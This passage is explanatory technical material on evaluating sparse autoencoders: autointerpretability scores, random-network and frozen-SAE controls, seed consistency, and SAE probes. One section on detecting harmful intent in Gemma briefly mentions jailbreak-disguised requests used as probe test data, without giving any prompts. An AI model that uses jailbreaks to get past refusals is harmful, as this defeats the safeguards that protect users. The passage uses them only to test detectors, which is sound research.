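Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. For each neuron it runs as follows:

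1. The researchers run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and pick the 20 that activate the neuron most. GPT-4 reads them, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It sees the explanation and some test texts, but not the activations, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the simulated activations *s* and the true activations *a* over all tokens *t*:

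*r* = Σₜ(*s*ₜ − *s̄*)(*a*ₜ − *ā*) / √(Σₜ(*s*ₜ − *s̄*)² · Σₜ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)²).

Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "on Wednesday or Thursday" are 0, 4, 0 and 0. Given the explanation "days of the week", a simulator might predict 0, 10, 0 and 10, which gives a correlation of 0.58. Given "Wednesday", it might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 1. The 10 is still too high, but correlation ignores scale.

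According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Bills and colleagues then searched that layer for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could explain well. They adjusted each direction to raise its score, and the average rose to 0.718. Cunningham and colleagues later graded their SAE latents the same way.

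Human judgments gave the score some support. Bills and colleagues worried that an explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way no human could follow, but when they checked, people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

### A yes-or-no test

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that take less. A latent is inactive on almost all text, so they reasoned that a good description mainly needs to let a reader predict whether the latent is active at all.

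In the detection test, a language model reads 40 short passages that activate a latent, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description of the latent. A scorer model then receives the description and a mixture of unmarked passages, five at a time, and answers 1 or 0 for whether each passage activates the latent. The share of correct answers is the latent's autointerpretability score. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places.

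Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection would cost $588 for 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.59 for detection, 0.60 for simulation and 0.69 for fuzzing, so the cheaper tests matched people's ratings about as well as simulation did.

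*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used 100 passages per latent in this test, 50 that activated it and 50 that did not. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included a similar test in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for comparing SAEs. They used 14 passages per latent, of which four activated it and ten were random. The mixture changes what a score means:

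| Scorer's answers | Score with 50 active and 50 inactive passages | Average score with 4 active and 10 inactive |
|---|---|---|
| "No" to everything | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| "Yes" to everything | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Misses a fifth of the active passages | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Wrongly accepts a fifth of the inactive passages | 0.90 | 0.86 |

With equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the feature, a score of 0.5 means the description was no help, and Paulo and colleagues found that randomly assigned descriptions scored about 0.5. A score of 0.9 means ten mistakes in 100 passages, but the description could be too narrow, too broad or a little of both. Under SAEBench's mixture, a scorer can reach 0.71 without reading anything, and a description that is too narrow lowers the score less than one that is too broad.

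Even with a score of 0.9, a latent may be active on fewer than 1% of the passages that the scorer accepts as fitting its description. Suppose the scorer accepts 45 of the 50 active passages and 5 of the 50 inactive ones. In ordinary text, the latent might be active in one passage in 1,000. Out of 100,000 passages, the scorer would then accept 90 of the 100 active ones and 9,990 of the inactive ones.

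The original goal was for a person to understand the model, but the test measures whether a language model can guess when one unit fires. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded evaluation, a volunteer read an explanation and predicted the model's output. Here a language model predicts the activity of one latent among perhaps millions, and that activity may have little to do with the output. People tend to rate high-scoring descriptions as fitting better, but those ratings don't show that anyone can use the descriptions to predict or correct the model.

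### Strong activations and convenient texts

Researchers often write descriptions from the passages that activate a latent most, where the pattern is clearest. For one latent, Paulo and colleagues got a description about buffers, things that separate or protect. At lower activations, the latent also responded to "buff" and to the television show *Buffy*. The description had a detection score of 0.74, while one written from passages across the whole range of activations scored 0.93. If the test had also used only the strongest activations, the first description would have seemed accurate.

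Sampling from the whole range of activations can also produce a worse description. For one latent that responded most strongly to food and leftovers, this method produced a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the description based on the strongest activations scored 0.89.

Weak activations also affect the model's behavior. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect.

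The source of the texts also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a seemingly consistent pattern in the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, could be illusory. One reason was that common text collections each cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. The researchers recommend repeating experiments on several datasets. An autointerpretability score cannot reveal this problem if the descriptions and the test passages come from the same collection.

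Human studies are often biased towards strong activations too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most of them show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most. This measures recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the description, but ignores precision, the share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron. The paper proposes measuring how well the description correlates with the neuron's activations across their whole range. *Rethinking crowdsourced evaluation of neuron explanations* reports that choosing more informative inputs and correcting for raters' errors cut the cost of such a study from $45,000 to $800. Having people rate millions of latents would still be too expensive, but they could check a sample.

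### Near misses

Suppose a latent responds to "stop" only after "don't", but its description is "the word 'stop'". A scorer relying on that description would wrongly predict that the latent is active on other uses of "stop". A detection test rarely exposes this error, because its inactive passages are usually random and few random passages contain "stop".

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) calculated how rarely the score of Bills and colleagues would expose an explanation that was too broad. That score used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation says "2000 and 2001", the mistake shows only if a random text contains "2001". If a share *p* of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 −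 (1 − *p*)⁵, which is about 0.5% when *p* is one in 1,000.

The researchers then audited 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, and they tested these in sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

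Among these 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with performance in the audit, so a researcher cannot use it to pick the best from this top group. The score may still separate good explanations from terrible ones, since all 300 had high scores to begin with.

Paulo and colleagues suggest using harder inactive passages, taken from texts that activate latents with similar directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions failed to distinguish such latents.

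### Latents that stay silent

A latent can also fail to activate on text that fits its description, as the "animal" latent did on every mention of pigs in the absorption example. This would barely lower its detection score, because the active passages all come from text where the latent activated, and few random passages mention pigs.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this gap in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The test doesn't use a description of the latent, so bad wording in a description can't affect the result.

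In a Gemma SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had autointerpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Raters compared GPT-4.1-mini's new passages with the originals and found 79% indistinguishable among those that failed to activate the latent, and 83% among those that did. Poorly written passages therefore explain little of the failure.

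Only about 6% of the high-scoring latents therefore had a serious problem. But the researchers had excluded 79% of the latents they first sampled, because they activated too rarely or stopped responding when the passage was shortened. Those latents may behave differently. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, while Karvonen and colleagues found that autointerpretability scores generally rose with width.

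In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a different cause in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. They checked whether a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while width made little difference. Rare latents often barely rank among the *k* largest, so a small change in wording can push them out. They added a training objective that keeps such latents ranked above others with similar activations, which raised rare-latent sensitivity by about nine percentage points.

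### Does the model use the latent?

Bills and colleagues came closer to this question with a test that replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. The test took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that the explanations don't cover a neuron's downstream effects and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

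Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested those effects by moving activations from one prompt to another. For example, a model reads "The year after 2023 is", but some of its neurons get the activations they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most of their tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the explanations had missed neurons that mattered.

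A latent with a clear effect can also score low. Paulo and colleagues found one, with a detection score of 0.6, that makes a Gemma model output words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. For such latents they propose an intervention score, which measures how much more probability a scorer assigns to the description when given text that the model wrote with the latent altered. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores.

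### Rare latents and busy ones

To grade a whole SAE, researchers usually average the scores of a random sample of latents. A latent active on one token in a million then counts as much as one active on every second token. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an imaginary SAE that would score well on this average without being interpretable. It has *M* latents for activation vectors of *N* numbers, with *M* much larger than *N*. Most of the latents (*M* − *N*) each mark one specific pair of words, and the other *N* alone reconstruct the vector.

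Suppose *N* is 1,000 and *M* is 100,000. The 99,000 word-pair latents are easy to describe and score 1.0. The other 1,000 are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.5, no better than guessing. The ordinary average is 0.995.

Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent's score *s*ᵢ by its frequency *f*ᵢ, the share of tokens on which it is active:

frequency-weighted score = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

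Each token completes only one word pair, so at most one word-pair latent is active on it, alongside about 500 other latents. Even if a word-pair latent were active on every token, the weighted score would be (1 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.5) / 501, or about 0.50. This is roughly the expected score of a latent picked at random from those active on a random token.

L0 would also reveal this extreme case, since about 500 latents are active on each token. Real SAEs have a milder version of the problem. Smith and colleagues report that both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs contain latents that are active on many tokens and often seem uninterpretable. An SAE can have a few of these latents and still have an ordinary L0.

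Karvonen and colleagues note that autointerpretability scores often do not distinguish between SAE designs. Smith and colleagues likewise found no clear pattern in the ordinary averages, but the weighted averages showed that nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose. However, the weighted score depends heavily on the choice of text, because a latent that is common in chats counts for more when the sample consists of chats.

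Smith and colleagues also changed the training penalty for JumpReLU SAEs to discourage latents that are active on more than about a tenth of tokens. The weighted scores tended to improve, but reconstruction got slightly worse. The researchers were unsure whether the change made the SAEs better. Some frequently active latents may represent something meaningful that nobody has worked out yet, and the penalty may split others into several less frequent latents that are just as hard to interpret.

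## Do the scores show that an autoencoder has learned anything?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the language model learned. Text has patterns of its own, and among 100,000 latents a few will match almost any concept by chance. Researchers measure these effects by scoring a control SAE that lacks something a good one should have. If the control does as well as the real SAE, the score must depend on something other than what the control lacks. The 2018 randomisation tests applied the same reasoning to attribution maps.

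### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on language models that had learned nothing. These were versions of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, whose weights were random. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and some of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. For a low baseline, the researchers ran the trained model on noise, giving each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

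A scorer model then graded 100 latents from each SAE with the fuzzing test, judging whether the marks in a passage were on the right tokens. SAEs trained on random models scored about as well as those trained on real models, while those trained on noise did little better than guessing. Explained variance was also broadly similar for real and random models, but often far lower for noise. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

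The individual latents do look different in random models. When all the weights of the largest model were random, one latent at layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Latents in other random versions responded to "tasks" or "small". Even a random model starts from the same vector each time it reads the same token, and traces of that vector reach the later layers, so an SAE can find the token there even though the model has learned nothing about it. Latents for a single token are also the easiest to describe.

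Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activations across tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to a single token and rises as its activations spread over more. In trained models the entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, while in random models it tended to stay low. Latents in random models that were active on many tokens usually had poor descriptions. Some latents in trained models had both high entropy and a good description, such as one at layer 20 that responded to pieces of surnames, including Dunham and Jolie, and scored 0.90. An average score doesn't show this difference, because a latent for surnames and a latent for "Stark" both count as well described.

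Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. In their SAE for a one-layer model with random weights, many latents each responded to a single token, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

It is less clear why an SAE can rebuild a random model's activations from so few latents. The embeddings may already be sparse combinations of features, and random weights may preserve this sparsity. If *x* = *Dz* with only a few nonzero entries in *z*, then multiplying by any matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has new directions but the same sparse *z*. Random networks may also create such structure. When Heap and colleagues fed pure noise through a small random network, SAEs could rebuild the output almost as sparsely as when the input was a sum of a few features. The researchers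 did not determine which cause matters more in language models.

In the first version of the paper, Heap and colleagues took the result as a sign that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the later version, they conclude more cautiously that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs trained on real models have found meaningful features, though the result does not imply that they fail to find them. The experiments support this later interpretation, since the entropy results show a difference that the scores do not. In the version published in 2026, Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their SAEs with ones trained on random models and develop measures of how abstract a latent is.

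### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They picked 3,200 random directions *f*ᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector as

*x* = Σᵢ *b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*f*ᵢ,

where *b*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is not, and *c*ᵢ is the feature's strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity were exactly right. For each true feature, the researchers found the latent whose direction had the highest cosine with it.

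The tests covered TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary by token. In the simpler setting, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

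In the more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about one in 16 vectors and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four had an explained variance of about 0.71, so the score did not reflect that TopK had found about five times as many features.

The SAEs found mostly the common features, which helps explain the high score. In this data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE that finds only those can rebuild much of each vector. Feature frequency cannot explain the score in the simpler setting, where three designs captured two thirds of the variance with latents that matched almost none of the features. With 3,200 latents and only 100 dimensions, an SAE can approximate a vector in many ways without using the directions that made it.

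TopK's success in the simpler setting shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of active latents leaves training less room for alternative solutions. But TopK does not always have this advantage. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on 16 kinds of artificial data with 768 dimensions. When all features were equally common, the average cosine between TopK's latents and the true features fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288, while a ReLU SAE's fell from 0.98 to 0.37. Recovery also got worse when some features were much rarer than others. Choi and colleagues note that nobody knows which of these settings is closest to a real model.

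Explained variance is not useless as a guide to recovery. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial data with correlated features. Among SAEs with 20 active latents, the designs with higher explained variance also recovered features better:

| Design | Explained variance | Average cosine between a feature and its closest latent |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
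| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The score ranked the designs correctly here, but a researcher who saw only BatchTopK's 0.80 would have had no reason to suspect how poorly its latents matched the features.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built controls by keeping parts of an SAE random. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder contains the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction. The researchers trained three controls alongside ordinary SAEs:

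- In the *frozen decoder*, every latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the rest of the SAE trains.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random. Training sets the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which are vectors of 2,304 numbers. Besides explained variance and autointerpretability, the researchers measured sparse probing, which here means the accuracy of a probe that can use only one latent. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

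The fourth measure, RAVEL, tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others. For example, a model should complete "Paris is in" with "France". The test passes the activations for "Paris" through the SAE and replaces the values of some latents with those from "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. The SAE then decodes the result, and the model continues the text. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

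Korznikov and colleagues report that their controls match fully trained SAEs. The controls scored 0.79 on explained variance, against 0.85 for the trained SAEs, 0.87 against 0.90 on autointerpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But these figures come from different controls. The probing result comes from the frozen decoder, while the close matches on explained variance and RAVEL come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than its name suggests.

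A direction *d* of length one that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start *r* has the form

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*,

where *u* is a direction of length one at right angles to *r*, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose *u* freely. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is almost thirty times what chance would provide. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any latent, and they infer that the control cannot learn meaningful directions. The calculation shows only that no latent can point almost straight at the feature. A latent can still have a cosine of 0.6 with it, and the encoder, which trains without restrictions, can learn to activate the latent when the feature is present.

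The researchers also tried stricter limits, which make it possible to see what happens as the learned component shrinks. These are results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, all starting from directions drawn evenly from the whole space:

| SAE | Largest learned component of a direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
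| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | No limit | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Removing the last 0.31 of the learned component lowers explained variance by 0.26, more than all the earlier restrictions combined. The RAVEL score also falls most at that step. The frozen decoder's explained variance rises to 0.57 when its random directions resemble the spread of real activations, but its RAVEL score stays at about 0.55. The fully frozen controls are therefore clearly worse than a trained SAE at rebuilding activations and editing facts.

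RAVEL scores also look better than they are, because an edit that changes nothing can score about 0.5. Such an edit fails to change the target fact but leaves all the others alone, as it should. One frozen decoder trained on Llama 3 8B failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.50, and still scored 0.49 on RAVEL. The fully trained SAE for the same layer scored 0.53. On that layer, and on a later layer of Gemma, the controls come close to the trained SAEs mainly because the trained SAEs score barely higher than an edit that changes nothing.

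Freezing the encoder is a better control for autointerpretability and sparse probing, because both depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A frozen or soft-frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so a good score with either decoder does not show that random latents are interpretable. The SAE with a frozen encoder does worse. Only about 30% of its latents had autointerpretability scores above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

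An SAE with its encoder frozen at random weights scored 0.64 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Random encoder weights are therefore enough for 0.14 of the trained SAE's 0.22 advantage over guessing, which makes its score much less impressive. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen encoder's score to the number of latents. Among tens of thousands, some will correlate with a concept by chance, and the test picks the best one.

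An SAE can score almost as well as usual on autointerpretability and RAVEL while most of each latent's direction is random, so good scores on these measures cannot show that a latent points along one of the model's own features. The experiments do not show that SAEs are no better than random ones, because over three runs per SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Three runs are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as ties. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and recommend training all three controls alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

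### Whether two runs find the same latents

If an SAE finds the features a model really uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets their starting weights. Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

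Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Larger SAEs overlapped less, which casts some doubt on the hope that adding latents will eventually complete the list of a model's features. Longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs trained with the L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, although TopK usually has lower error at the same L0. Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common, but those SAEs were smaller.

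The latents that appeared in only one SAE had worse descriptions on average than shared latents, but many had good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The closest latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to stray characters inside words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that such a latent could exist. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

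Two SAEs with different latents may still have captured the same information, because they can cover the same few dimensions with different sets of directions, just as two maps can use different grids for the same area. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues that supports this. In that work, the latents that changed from seed to seed carried little information useful for reconstruction or prediction, and they clustered in small subspaces that recurred across seeds. This would make an SAE more trustworthy as a summary of the activations, but it would not help someone who wants to interpret a single latent's direction.

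Checking whether latents reproduce across seeds can reveal differences that the usual scores miss. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs with different seeds both learn the same component *u* for some latent. Their directions for that latent are 0.8*r*₁ + 0.6*u* and 0.8*r*₂ + 0.6*u*. Since *r*₁ and *r*₂ are almost at right angles, the cosine between the two directions is about 0.6² = 0.36. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, the two SAEs would not share this latent, even though each might score nearly as well as a fully trained SAE.

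Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap between scores and latents when they varied the amount of training data. They trained four SAE designs on activations from three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens and the same number of training steps each time. SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million. Sparse probing scores with one latent were close even at 5 million tokens, and autointerpretability scores sometimes improved with less data. Several other SAEBench measures also showed no steady benefit from more data, though Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using two of them.

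The latents took much longer to settle. After 5 million tokens of training, only 2% of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B matched those of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. A 29% match may be better than it sounds, because the 500-million-token SAE is only one possible outcome of training. Paulo and Belrose found overlaps of only 30% to 42% between SAEs trained on identical data.

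More data alone may not solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, an SAE trained on a random sample of the activations will approach the same latents as one trained on all of them. Their proof requires that training get close to the best solution and that there be only one best set of latents, apart from their order. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice. They blame the training objective, which has many solutions that small changes to the weights cannot improve.

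Choi and colleagues suspect that the encoder is at fault. It computes each latent's activation in one step, without accounting for which other latents are active. In the earlier example of three features that share two neurons, this method gave 0.5 for each of two active features whose true strength was 1. Searching for the smallest set of strengths that rebuilds the activations gives the correct answer of 1, 1 and 0. Their method, ConSDL, runs this search for every input during training. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings. On real vision and language models, its directions were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs, and its activations were 35.9% more consistent.

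In the artificial settings, methods that gave more consistent directions also recovered the true ones better, with a correlation of 0.90. That makes consistency a promising test for real models, where researchers cannot check recovery directly. But a method can make the same mistake in every run. Training favours feature absorption, for example, so every run could end with an "animal" latent that stays off for pigs.

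## Do sparse autoencoders make better classifiers?

Controls for uninformative scores can't show whether an SAE is useful, so researchers tested SAEs on the downstream task of classifying texts from a model's activations. The baseline was a simple method that could already do this, a linear probe trained directly on the activations.

### Why a few latents might do better

An SAE probe is a sparse probe with latents in place of neurons. It uses only the *k* latents whose average activations differ most between the two classes.

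Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought SAE probes might do better than linear probes on new kinds of data. They did not expect this on familiar data, because a linear probe uses the labels to find its own direction, while an SAE learns its latents without any information about the task. Besides the true signal, which holds everywhere, a probe can learn noise, which is peculiar to the training examples, and spurious correlations, which hold for one kind of data but not for others. Enough training data removes most of the noise. But if the harmful requests in a collection happen to be longer than the harmless ones, a probe trained on more data from that collection can still rely on length, even though it is irrelevant.

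A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, so it can combine many weak signals of text length, while a probe on five SAE latents has only five weights. If those latents represent concepts such as danger and violence, the smaller probe has few ways to pick up length. This argument assumes that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts and that the SAE has a latent for each.

### Detecting harmful intent in Gemma

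The team's test, published in March 2025, used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They also wrote harmless requests that contained alarming text, such as one that asked only how many words a harmful request had. They labeled each request harmful or harmless regardless of whether the model would refuse it.

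The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and tested out of distribution on another 3,850 from different collections. The test examples used jailbreaks and harmless disguises that did not appear in training.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. SAE probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse out of distribution. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

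DeepMind's linear probe did far better than Wang and colleagues' probes, which missed most harmful requests from unfamiliar collections. One likely reason is that wording was a poor guide to harmfulness in DeepMind's training data. The team had also used SAE latents to find and remove accidental formatting differences, which presumably helped the linear probe. Because the linear probe scored 0.999, the experiment could show that SAE probes were worse but left almost no room to show that they were better.

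Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. A reconstruction has as many numbers as the original and doesn't restrict the probe to a few latents, so any loss must come from what the SAE changed or left out. The losses compared with a probe on the original activations were:

| Data | Original SAE | SAE fine-tuned on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
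| Test, same kind of data | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Out of distribution | 0.048 | 0.039 |

If these are losses in AUROC, the original SAE raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. The original activations *x* are the sum of the reconstruction *x̂* and an error *e*, so a probe with weights *w* gives *w* · *x* = *w* · *x̂* + *w* · *e*. Training on the reconstruction removes the last term. On familiar data, other patterns can make up for the missing term, so the loss of 0.0018 there did not predict the much larger loss on new data. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the out-of-distribution loss, so a lack of chat data in the SAE's training explains little of it.

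### Adding SAE probes to a set of methods

Harmful intent is only one task, and it might happen to suit linear probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and telling whether a place is in Manhattan. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

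They wanted to know whether someone who already had good methods would gain anything from SAE probes. On each dataset they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including a linear probe and a small neural network. They picked the one with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the set and picked again. An invented example shows how an extra option can make things worse:

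| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SAE probe | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Without the SAE probe, the researcher picks the neural network and gets 0.90 on the test set, but when the SAE probe is available, the researcher picks it instead and gets 0.88. Picking by test score would hide this drop, because adding a method could then never lower the best result. The study's lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they made this mistake at first. SAE probes seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers chose methods by validation score.

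With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to help more when a good linear probe is hard to learn, so they made the data worse in four ways:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
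- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested the probes on inputs of a different kind from the training data.

When data was scarce or unbalanced, the procedure picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but they did not improve performance on average. Validation data would be a poor basis for choosing a probe when labels were wrong or inputs had shifted, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with a linear probe. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels, and it often did worse on the eight datasets with shifted inputs.

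One of those eight tested whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. It did not respond to the French phrase. The latent was relevant to the task but narrower than its description, a fault that an autointerpretability test on English passages would not reveal.

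Removing spurious latents recovered only a small part of the performance lost when the data changed. A language model ranked the eight latents in a probe by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. Choosing a few relevant concepts wasn't enough, because the latents themselves did not carry over to the new data.

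### How to combine the tokens of a text

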